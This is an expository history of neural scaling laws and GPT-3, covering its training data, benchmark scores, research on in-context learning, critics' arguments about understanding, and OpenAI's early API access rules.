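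"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" modelled the loss during training as the sum of two parts. One comes from the model's limited size, N, and shrinks as N^−0.077. The other comes from unfinished training and shrinks much faster, as the number of updates raised to the power −0.76. If a developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and performs 1 per cent fewer updates to keep computation the same, the first part falls by 0.077 per cent and the second rises by 0.76 per cent. These changes cancel when the second part is about a tenth of the first, so the developer should stop training while the loss is still about 10 per cent above the level it would eventually reach. By the paper's calculation, this reaches the same loss as training a smaller model to within 2 per cent of its eventual level, using a model 2.7 times as large, about an eighth as many updates and 65 per cent less computation.

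The best model size for a given amount of computation, C, grows as C^0.73, and the amount of text grows as C^0.27. With ten times the computation, a developer should use a model 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as much text. Nearly all of the extra text should go into larger batches, which many processors can work on at once, so the number of consecutive updates barely needs to increase.

Brown and colleagues cited this analysis as their reason for training much larger models on far fewer tokens than usual. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, compared with about 5,600 for RoBERTa-Large. For the same amount of computation as GPT-3, the formulas give an even larger model, with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters depending on the batch size, trained on even fewer tokens, under 200 billion.

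Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had found the opposite, that the best model size grew more slowly than the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned the disagreement but did not resolve it. In March 2022, other researchers found that large models had been trained on too little text.

### Shape and design

The number of parameters affected a model's loss far more than their arrangement did. A model with 6 layers and vectors of length 4,288 had a loss within 3 per cent of that of a model with GPT-2's shape (48 layers and vectors of length 1,600). Only models with a single layer or extreme proportions departed clearly from the trend. Brown and colleagues could therefore choose GPT-3's dimensions mainly to divide the work efficiently among GPUs.

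The finding covers only variations on the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues also trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. These predicted the early tokens of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but did worse on later tokens, where a model has more earlier text to draw on.

### Where the laws stop

Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formulas to measurements and wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of the formulas. They compared these to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. Physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of those molecules, but nobody had a comparable derivation for language models, so it was hard to tell when the formulas would fail. Theorists have since proposed several mechanisms, but Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still cautions that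 a scaling law may summarise results without fully explaining their cause.

The laws had to break down at some scale, because they implied that loss would approach zero, and no model can predict every word a person will write. The team also found that the laws contradicted each other. Its recommended use of compute, C, increased the training text as C^0.27, but avoiding overfitting required the text to grow as about C^0.54. At around 10,000 petaFLOP-days, with a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the loss predicted from compute would fall below the loss predicted from data. The researchers speculated that a model at this point might have extracted all the reliable information in text.

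"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" put the uncertainty in the crossing point at a factor of ten in either direction, so GPT-3, at 3,640 petaFLOP-days, was already within the range. The crossing point did not prevent larger training runs, and in 2025 Grok-3 used more than a hundred times that much computation. By then developers had dropped the paper's advice on how much text to train on, which had produced the contradiction.

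A more practical limitation is that the loss is an average over all tokens and does not predict performance on any particular task. Kaplan and colleagues compared it to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show which technologies produced it. In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave the example of a model that always chooses correctly between "he" and "she". Its text makes far more sense than that of a model that guesses, but Branwen estimated that its average loss is less than 0.02 bits per character lower. In 2026, researchers were still arguing about how well they can forecast abilities from loss.

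### A calculable investment

Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million. Before 2020, a laboratory considering such a run had little basis for predicting how well the model would perform. With the scaling laws, it could train a series of small models for a fraction of the cost and extrapolate the trend in their loss to the full budget. If the trend was already flattening, it could cancel the run.

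Brown and colleagues also used GPT-3 to test whether the power law held at larger scales. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and extended the range of computation by another two orders of magnitude. They found at most a slight departure from the power law.

Ilya Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and an author of the GPT-3 paper, told Dwarkesh Patel in a November 2025 interview that scaling appealed to companies as "a very low-risk way of investing your resources", whereas a company that pays for research cannot know whether its researchers will come up with anything. This is right about a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, which developers could estimate in advance. But they could not use the scaling laws to estimate how useful the model would be or what customers would pay for it, so the commercial risk remained.

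### The scaling hypothesis

Some people read the straight lines as evidence about intelligence itself. They could draw on *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), which Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, had published in March 2019. Sutton argued that in 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had proved the most effective by a large margin. He wrote that researchers kept building their own knowledge into their programs, which helped at first but then held back progress. As computation became cheaper, simpler methods overtook these programs.

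Sutton's examples include the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. These examples are persuasive about the long run but give little help in choosing a method beforehand, since many general methods have also failed. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems still have some built-in structure. The essay also doesn't estimate how much a given amount of computation will improve results, which Kaplan and colleagues did for language models ten months later.

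Branwen's essay took the argument further after GPT-3 appeared. The strong form of the scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that scales, such as the transformer, they need only train larger networks on more varied data. Increasingly sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that data. Branwen attributed a weaker version to Google's laboratory DeepMind, where researchers supposedly expected to need many separate algorithms and to scale up each one.

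The case for the strong version is based on what a model still has to learn as its loss falls. A model that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits for each one. By Branwen's rough figures, learning how common each letter is brings this down to about 5 bits, and sentences begin to make sense at about 2. People reach about 0.7. To close the remaining gap, a model has to predict things like whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak, or what ice cream does in a freezer. Branwen argued that to predict every text as well as a person could, a model would have to understand what the person understands.

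The argument describes a perfect or near-perfect predictor but does not show that training will produce one. Branwen raised this objection too, noting that learning to reason might take more text than exists, or that models might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Branwen had expected the curves to bend before 100 billion parameters, and took GPT-3's results as evidence against these doubts. But one of the essay's main figures, that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss from 3.3 to 1.73, is wrong because the first number uses base-2 logarithms and the second uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units, GPT-2's loss was about 2.3, so the fall was about 25 per cent. Branwen also extrapolated that a model with a thousand times GPT-3's computation would have a loss of 1.24, but admitted having no idea what it could do.

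Sutskever, whom Branwen had named as one of the few believers in the hypothesis, had become more cautious by 2025. He told Patel that the supply of text for pretraining was finite and that he doubted another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. By then, developers were also spending heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and learns from its scores. It is therefore impossible to tell from the progress of later models how far pretraining alone would have gone.

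### The sceptics of 2020

Many language researchers thought scaling was the wrong path. A month before GPT-3's publication, Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argued in *Experience Grounds Language* that people understand one another because they share experience of a physical and social world. They acknowledged the success of models trained on text alone, but thought the field also needed to study language in that wider context.

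They supported this with a result on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Doubling the size of the largest models, to 17 billion parameters, had raised the record by only 1.5 percentage points, and they concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". But the scaling law for parameters predicts that one doubling will reduce loss by only 5 per cent. GPT-3, ten times as large as the previous record holder, raised the score from 68 to 76 per cent without seeing any examples of the task. That is about 2.4 points per doubling, so returns on this test had not yet begun to shrink. The result did not settle the larger question of whether a model can learn what words mean from text alone.

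Other critics objected to the price. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen recalled that many people had scoffed at GPT-3 as a colossal waste because it was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 but did only moderately better on benchmarks. Branwen was not a neutral witness, but other laboratories were slow to follow OpenAI. By late October 2020, five months after GPT-3's publication, Branwen knew of no new model of the same general design with more than 17 billion parameters.

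## May 2020: What GPT-3 could and could not do

The scaling laws predicted GPT-3's loss, but loss does not show which tasks a model can do. To find out, Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 dozens of tests, including trivia, translation, arithmetic and word puzzles, without fine-tuning it for any of them. They specified each task in the prompt, the text that a model receives and continues.

### Eight models and their training text

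The team trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. The name GPT-3 usually means the largest. The design was almost the same as GPT-2's, except that alternate layers restricted attention to bands of nearby positions, which saves computation. Each model could take in 2,048 tokens at once, twice as many as GPT-2, and each trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of sources:

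| Source | Tokens available | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (filtered web pages) | 410 billion | 60% |
| WebText2 (pages linked on Reddit) | 19 billion | 22% |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 8% |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 8% |
| English Wikipedia | 3 billion | 3% |

The team sampled more often from the sources it considered better. WebText2 held less than 4 per cent of the available text but supplied 22 per cent of the text used in training. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, began as 45 terabytes of compressed text of very uneven quality. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell raw crawl pages from their better collections, kept mainly the pages that resembled those collections, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They had removed other languages for GPT-2 and no longer did so, but 93 per cent of the words were still English.

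### Setting a task in the prompt

Brown and colleagues ran most tests in three ways. In a zero-shot test, the prompt contains an instruction and a question but no solved examples. A one-shot test adds one solved example. A few-shot test adds as many as will fit in 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100. Here is a short few-shot prompt in the style of one of their word puzzles:

```
Please unscramble the letters into a word, and write that word:
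s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n = succession
k!e.t t/l e = kettle
r e!c.i p r o c.a/l =
```

The model predicts the text after the last equals sign, and the correct continuation is "reciprocal". The instruction is slightly misleading because the letters are already in order and only the stray characters need to be removed, but the two solved lines make the task clear. The prompt in the real test contained 100 solved puzzles. The model's parameters do not change, so nothing it gains from the examples carries over to the next prompt.

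For multiple-choice questions, the team compared the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers, adjusted for their length. Some answers are common phrases that a model finds likely after almost anything. On three tests the researchers corrected for this with a ratio:

score = p(answer | question) / p(answer | "Answer:")

Suppose the model gives "the sun" a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.01 after the bare word "Answer:", while "photosynthesis" gets 0.01 and 0.0001. The scores are 2 and 100, so the model's choice counts as "photosynthesis", although "the sun" had the higher probability after the question. (These figures are invented.)

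### The scores

| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0, best fine-tuned system |
| Natural Questions (detailed facts) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5, fine-tuned system |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0, previous record |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6, best fine-tuned system |
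| English-to-French translation (BLEU) | 25.2 | 28.3 | 32.6 | 45.6, best trained translator |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57, average college applicant |

The TriviaQA result was surprising because the system that scored 68.0 could look up answers in an index of 21 million documents, whereas GPT-3 had only its parameters. GPT-2 had scored 5 when translating from English to French. GPT-3 did much better, though it was weaker when translating out of English than into it. The gap was widest for Romanian, where it scored 21.0 from English and 39.5 into English. The team suspected that the gap came from the tokenizer, which it had built for GPT-2 from almost entirely English text.

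SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, allows a direct comparison with fine-tuned models. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 with 32 examples of each task in the prompt. A BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. A user with a few dozen examples could therefore match a fine-tuned system from 2018, but anyone who had a large labelled dataset and needed accuracy still did better to fine-tune.

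The arithmetic tests were new. Each had 2,000 random problems in plain words, and only the exact answer counted.

| Problem | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0% | 86.4% | 98.9% |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3% | 78.7% | 94.2% |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
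| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5% | 14.0% | 26.8% |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7% | 3.5% | 9.3% |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8% | 3.8% | 9.9% |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 9.8% | 14.3% | 21.3% |

GPT-3 could conceivably have memorised all 10,000 possible two-digit additions, but there are a million three-digit ones. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions in their test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17. The search would have missed sums set out in a table or embedded in a sentence, but not enough of them to explain a score of 80 per cent. The researchers also noticed that wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one, and took this as a sign that the model was calculating. That evidence is weaker, because a model that had memorised only single-digit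 sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit problems, and the jump from there to GPT-3's performance later became a standard example in arguments about whether abilities appear suddenly.

### The growing value of examples

Most of these scores were below the records of the time. GPT-3 stood out from GPT-2 in how much it improved when the prompt contained examples, and in how that improvement grew with model size. The next table gives the few-shot score minus the zero-shot score, in percentage points, for four of the eight models.

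| Test | 125 million | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing stray characters | 0.1 | 4.2 | 26.4 | 58.9 |
| Natural Questions | 1.1 | 5.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 |
| LAMBADA | −20.7 | −6.6 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| SAT analogies | −5.1 | −3.5 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| TriviaQA | 2.8 | 12.4 | 15.7 | 6.9 |

On LAMBADA and the analogies, examples made the smallest model worse and the largest one better. In LAMBADA, the missing word always ends the sentence, but an ordinary language model isn't given that constraint and may predict a word that continues the sentence. Solved examples with a blank at the end can help by showing that the answer is exactly one word. The small models could not infer this from the examples, and even GPT-3 needed more than one.

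TriviaQA is an exception. The gain from examples peaked at 13 billion parameters, perhaps because the largest model already did well without them. Gains in percentage points can also mislead when a small model scores near zero with or without examples. Still, across 42 benchmarks, the average few-shot score rose faster with model size than the average zero-shot score. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey from Stanford, calls the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples "mostly absent" in GPT-2.

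This mattered more than any one score because it made a language model easier to apply to a new task. BERT had to be fine-tuned for each task, whereas anyone who could write a few examples could try one on GPT-3 in minutes, and a single copy could serve every user. The trend also suggested that a still larger model would need less help. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop OpenAI held with Stanford in October 2020 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a bigger model and more data, and that several expected the trend to continue.

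### What GPT-3 got wrong

GPT-3 was bad at comparing two pieces of text. On ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 36.8, 34.0 and 40.2 per cent in the three rounds, even with examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 33 per cent. On WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4 per cent, no better than guessing, and OpenAI could not find a wording of the prompt that helped. On reading questions from Chinese high-school English exams, it scored 46.8 per cent, against 90.0 for the best fine-tuned system.

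Brown and colleagues suggested that the left-to-right design was a partial cause. GPT-3 processes the first sentence before it reaches the second and, unlike BERT, cannot use the second to reinterpret the first. They had not tested this explanation by training a bidirectional model of the same size.

The model also failed almost every time at reversing a word. With 100 examples in the prompt, it succeeded at tasks such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects" 0.4 per cent of the time. It did better at other puzzles, such as restoring a word whose first letters had been moved to the end (37.9 per cent). All these puzzles are harder for a language model than they look, because the model receives a common word as one or two tokens rather than as separate letters.

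In longer texts, GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself and became incoherent, although readers could barely distinguish its short news articles from real ones. The team also noticed that it had trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge, even though it scored a record 82.8 per cent on PIQA, a benchmark of physical common sense.

The leading models of 2026 no longer have these weaknesses. They easily reverse words, add long numbers and answer the question about the cheese, and they can keep to a subject over many pages. Much of the improvement in arithmetic came from letting a model write out its working or run a program, whereas GPT-3 had to produce the answer at once.

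Brown and colleagues also expected the method itself to reach a limit. The training objective gives every token equal weight, even trivial ones, and text alone leaves out most of what people know from seeing and handling things. GPT-3 had also processed far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. They proposed learning from human judgments, reinforcement learning, and training on images, and developers later adopted all three.

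### Test questions in the training text

When a model is trained on much of the web, its training data may include the questions later used to test it. Before training GPT-3, the OpenAI team tried to prevent this with software that removed any run of 13 words a training document shared with a benchmark, along with 200 characters on either side. But a bug made the filter fail on long documents such as books. By the time the team noticed, retraining the model would have cost too much.

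The researchers instead estimated afterwards how much memorised answers had inflated GPT-3's scores. For each benchmark, they set aside every question that shared a run of words with the training text, usually 8 to 13 words depending on the benchmark, and scored GPT-3 on the remaining "clean" questions. If memorisation had inflated the original score, the clean score should be lower.

The check for overlap with the training text flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed when those questions were excluded. Many flags were false alarms. On three reading tests, the check flagged over 90 per cent of questions because the passages came from the web, but the questions and answers were not in the training text. In the word-reversal test, it flagged palindromes such as "kayak", which a model can "reverse" by copying.

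Overlap with the training text was more serious for some benchmarks. The team found 132 of the 273 Winograd pronoun puzzles there, in a different format, and the score on clean puzzles was 2.6 per cent lower. On PIQA, GPT-3 scored 89.9 per cent on questions flagged for overlap and 79.3 per cent on clean ones. A model one twenty-fifth the size showed a similar drop, and since a small model can memorise less, the team suspected that the flagged questions were easier. It could not prove this, and marked the Winograd and PIQA results with an asterisk. It dropped several benchmarks built from Wikipedia and children's books because the training text contained nearly all of them.

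The method has two weaknesses. The clean questions may be easier or harder than the rest, which could hide any effect of memorisation, and a search for identical words misses paraphrases. *Memorization in In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2024) later found that putting examples in a prompt, as GPT-3's few-shot tests did, tends to bring out memorised training data. When examples improved a model's performance, the gain correlated strongly with the amount of memorised material. This doesn't show that memorisation caused the gains, but it is a reason to trust GPT-3's scores on newly invented puzzles more than its scores on published benchmarks.

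### Learning a task or recognising it

Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning", but said they did not know whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the examples in a prompt or only used them to identify tasks it had picked up in pretraining. They expected the answer to vary by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate French in pretraining, because 64 pairs of sentences are too few to learn the language from. Its use of invented words looked more like learning from the prompt. Given the definition that "to screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote a sentence that began "We screeghed at each other for several minutes".

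Some researchers describe recognition as a form of Bayesian inference:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(answer | task, question) × p(task | examples)

The sum covers all the tasks that the model learned in pretraining. The examples make some tasks more probable and others less, but they do not teach the model how to do any of them. If this is right, the examples don't have to be correct, as long as they look like the intended task.

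Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested that prediction. They took prompts with 16 solved examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, and replaced the correct labels with random ones. Across 26 datasets and six models, with GPT-3 tested on six of the datasets, accuracy usually fell by no more than five percentage points. Other changes had larger effects. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered most models' accuracy by 3 to 16 points, and with the usual way of prompting, replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16. The models apparently took the kind of text, the possible answers and the format from the examples, and relied on pretraining for the rest. Min and colleagues concluded that the models did not learn new tasks from the prompt if learning means picking up the link between inputs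 and labels, but that they did in a broader sense that includes adapting to a format.

Reversed labels are a stronger test than random ones because they give the model a consistent rule to follow. If every positive review in the prompt is labelled "negative", a model that learns from the prompt should reverse its own answers too. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) found that reversed labels usually lowered performance significantly. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) compared models of different sizes and scored them against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score below 50 per cent. Small models hardly changed their answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a successor to GPT-3, fell from 90.3 to 22.5 per cent, where perfect reversal would have produced 9.7 per cent.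 The original GPT-3 fell to about 50 per cent, so the examples weakened its old associations but could not replace them.

OpenAI had not disclosed the size or training of text-davinci-002, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of size. Google's PaLM models differed only in size, and they showed the same pattern. Training a model to follow instructions had the opposite effect. The instruction-trained versions of PaLM never scored below chance, even when every label in the prompt was wrong, though they were better than the original models at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar".

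Both processes therefore seem to be real. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) measured them separately in GPT-3 and two other model families. Recognition gave a useful score at every size but did not improve with larger models or more examples, while learning improved with both. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traced the two to different attention heads, the units within a layer that each do their own attention calculation. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more did worse at in-context learning. It is less clear why a model favours one strategy over another. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) proposes that this depends on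 a tradeoff during training between how well each strategy predicts the text and how complex it is.

A model can reach a correct answer by copying an example instead of applying a rule. In *From Copying to Composition*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which the two methods give different answers. One prompt defines endings for made-up words: "or" for big, "il" for small, "um" for one and "nak" for many. It gives three example combinations, including "big one zud = zud-or-um", and asks for "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the closest example gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 openly available models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight the correct one, and three fell between. Size did not determine which answer a model preferred, since the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model copied and the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model applied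 the rule.

The amount of training seems to matter. Yang and colleagues tested saved versions of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-7B from different stages of pretraining. Somewhere between 336 billion and 630 billion tokens, the words of the question began to influence the answer more than the closest example did. Accuracy rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model could write the correct form without a list of options at about 3.6 trillion. Pythia and GPT-3 were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens, which hints that GPT-3 might have copied too, but GPT-3 was 25 times the size of OLMo-2-7B and Yang and colleagues did not test it.

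Tests of in-context learning have become much harder since 2020. *CL-bench* (2026) has 1,899 tasks that depend on new knowledge supplied in the prompt, with about 17 marking criteria for each. The best model tested by February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 per cent. *MMCL-Bench* (May 2026) tests whether models can learn a rule or procedure from images and apply it to a new one. The models of the time struggled, sometimes because they misread the image and sometimes because they lost track of a rule over several steps. Stronger models have appeared since both tests. The tests also measure a far more demanding skill than GPT-3's, which was to continue a pattern within 2,048 tokens.

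### The dispute over understanding

People argued separately about whether GPT-3 understood anything. In July 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published *Climbing towards NLU*, written before GPT-3 appeared. They defined meaning as the relation between words and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends, and argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning because text contains only the words.

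Bender and Koller illustrated this with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two islands, each with a stranded English speaker. Once it has listened long enough to predict the replies well, it cuts the cable and impersonates one of the speakers. Its small talk is convincing. Then the other speaker, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus, which has never seen a stick or a bear, would have nothing useful to say.

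Bender and Koller's argument combines a definition with a prediction. Under their definition, no performance could show that a model trained only on text understands language. Their prediction about what such a model will be unable to do can be tested, and it has held up poorly. In an appendix, they showed GPT-2 failing to complete "Three plus five equals" and suggested that the problem was beyond any pure language model. GPT-3 was already getting two-digit sums right. One reason may be that people write so much about sticks, bears and sums that text holds more information about the world than the octopus story suggests. Today's leading models no longer test the argument cleanly, because developers also train them on images and on the results of the models' own actions.

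In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (MIT Technology Review, 2020), the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis used examples to argue that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". In one prompt, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 suggested cutting the door in half with a table saw.

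*Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* reports all 157 tests that were run, which makes the work easy to criticise. The prompts were first tried on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and those that got sensible answers were discarded without being counted. The paper states openly that the remaining prompts were not a representative sample. The failures are genuine, but nobody can calculate from them how often GPT-3 failed.

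Critics also objected to the form of the prompts. GPT-3 continues a text in whatever way seems likely, and a story that dwells on a suspicious drink may well end in a poisoning. Users could get better answers by adding an instruction to answer sensibly or a few solved examples. On this view, a bad answer shows only that one prompt failed to bring out the model's knowledge. That is a fair point about GPT-3's abilities, but its sensitivity to wording is also a defect, because a person would not need the question reworded several times to realise that grape juice is harmless. Someone who already knows the right answer can also keep changing the prompt until it appears.

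Marcus had made similar criticisms of GPT-2, and users found that GPT-3 handled those earlier examples well. The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* in 2022 that each larger model would avoid the mistakes Marcus had found in the last. Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, admitted to having "a shtick" but did not give up the argument. Alexander was right about the particular mistakes, and current models give sensible answers to the questions about the juice and the table. It is less clear that size was the reason, since developers also changed much else about their models.

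In March 2022, a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, *is open ai cooking the books on gpt 3* (2022), reported on repeated tests of GPT-3. The model had earlier invented explanations for absurd correlations, such as one between Donald Trump's tweets and prices in Argentina, but now it answered every time that there was no known reason for the correlation. The post raised the suspicion that OpenAI had corrected the answers by hand. A more ordinary explanation is that two months earlier OpenAI had switched customers by default to versions fine-tuned on human ratings. The published prompts and their criticisms might also have ended up in later training data. Outsiders could not check these explanations without the model's weights.

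## June 2020 to 2022: Who could use GPT-3, and on what terms

On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper appeared, OpenAI began offering access to the model through an API. It never published the weights. OpenAI had withheld the largest GPT-2 model for nine months before releasing it, after which it could no longer control how the model was used. Because it kept GPT-3's weights private, OpenAI had to keep deciding who could use the model and for what.

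### Why OpenAI sold access

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the models. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations besides large companies could afford to run the models themselves, but small businesses could afford to use the API. OpenAI could also cut off a customer who misused the API, but could not take back a published model.

The second reason explains why an API was useful but not why OpenAI withheld the weights, since it could have offered both. The other two reasons favour withholding them. Free copies of GPT-3 would have competed with OpenAI's product, and nobody could have enforced OpenAI's rules on the people running them. Since the commercial and safety motives led to the same decision, it's unclear from the decision which mattered more.

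### The rules for customers

The API began as a private test, which The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) described as free for two months. Everyone else joined a waiting list, and by September OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications. Developers who got in could experiment, but needed a second approval before launching an app. OpenAI's reviewers asked how risky the app was, who would use it, and how the developer would deal with misuse.

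OpenAI also asked how open-ended each application was. An application that lets anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject is as useful to a spammer as GPT-3 itself. OpenAI therefore looked for restrictions, such as a person checking the output, a limit on its length or a narrow range of topics. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes how a developer could restrict a chatbot to mathematics. The application places each user's question below a few example questions and answers. In one example, someone asks about the 1996 US presidential election and the chatbot replies that it only answers questions about mathematics. This uses few-shot prompting as a safety measure, which is reliable only to the extent that GPT-3 continues the pattern in the examples.

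OpenAI considered some uses generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, including spam, harassment, radicalisation and astroturfing (faking grassroots support). It judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case.

Once an application was running, OpenAI monitored it and limited how much text it could generate and how fast. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company capped the length of outputs because past propagandists had written long misleading articles. A pilot study then found that the caps had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came to suspect that short posts drawing attention to misleading material were a greater risk.

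The waiting list ended on 18 November 2021, after 17 months. VentureBeat's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 generally available through its API* reported that more than 300 applications had been using GPT-3 by March 2021. From November, any developer in what OpenAI (2021) called "supported countries" could sign up and start experimenting, though OpenAI still reviewed applications before launch. It offered developers a free content filter and banned nine kinds of content: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, adult material, political campaigning, spam, deception and malware. Adult material was banned because OpenAI's software could not reliably tell acceptable uses from harmful ones.

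### Microsoft's exclusive licence

On 22 September 2020, Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3" for use in its own products. Microsoft had built the supercomputer on which OpenAI trained the model, and its cloud service hosted the API. Only Microsoft had a licence to the underlying model, but other customers could still buy GPT-3's output through the API. OpenAI (2020) told them that their access would not change, and InfoQ's *Microsoft Obtains Exclusive License for GPT-3 AI Model* (2020) also noted that the API would continue despite the word "exclusively".

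Microsoft presented the deal as part of a platform that "democratizes AI technology". Shevlane distinguishes two meanings of that word: letting many people use a technology, and giving them a collective say in how it is designed and deployed. The API and Microsoft's products could do the first, but neither gave users a say. The licence also shows that OpenAI did not base its decisions about access on safety alone.

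### The workshop of October 2020

Three weeks later, on 14 October, researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. Their fields included computer science, linguistics, philosophy, political science, communications and cyber policy. The published summary, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, reports opinions without saying who held them, because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule. Two of its four authors, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, worked for OpenAI at the time.

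One participant said that GPT-3 had a large "capability surface". It could summarise, chat, search, and write essays and code, and it accepted any text as input. Nobody could list everything it might do or check that every use was safe. Participants agreed that OpenAI could restrict uses more easily if it offered the model through an API instead of publishing it. But that raised the question "who gets access and why?" Red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model's dangerous uses in order to find them, takes many outsiders, and any of them could misuse the model.

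Participants suggested that a developer such as OpenAI might have a lead of only six to nine months before others reproduced its results. Other companies' models provided the first test of this estimate in 2021. Participants widely agreed that the leading developers should use this time to set norms for the field. Some proposed giving universities more computing power so that academics could inform decisions about deployment, and one suggested laws requiring people to disclose AI-generated text.

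Several participants objected to leaving decisions about language models to companies. Some thought a company like OpenAI had no standing to decide on society's behalf which biases to remove from a model. One warned that companies would probably make harmful choices about which jobs to automate. Participants also noted that content filters can hurt the people they are meant to protect, for example by blocking members of a minority who have reclaimed a slur.

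The group disagreed about whether GPT-3 understood language. Some thought understanding requires intentions, or a grasp of cause and effect. Others thought it comes by degrees, or that a model might not need it, since someone who spoke no French had won the French Scrabble championships. The group largely agreed that developers would soon train more models on images and sound as well as text.

The summary ends with ten research questions. Four are technical: why models improve so much with scale, where that improvement will stop, how to find the limits of a model's abilities, and how to build models that learn efficiently from more than text. Three are about how to steer models towards human values, how to deal with bias in enormous datasets, and how universities could get enough computing power to develop safeguards. Two concern misuse: whether spammers or states are the greater worry, and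 how much less money and skill they would need with a language model. The last is about how to balance security, replicability and fairness in deciding who may use a model, and what tests would show that it is safe for a particular purpose.

OpenAI was already answering the question of access case by case. Its rules met their most public difficulty in a computer game.

### AI Dungeon

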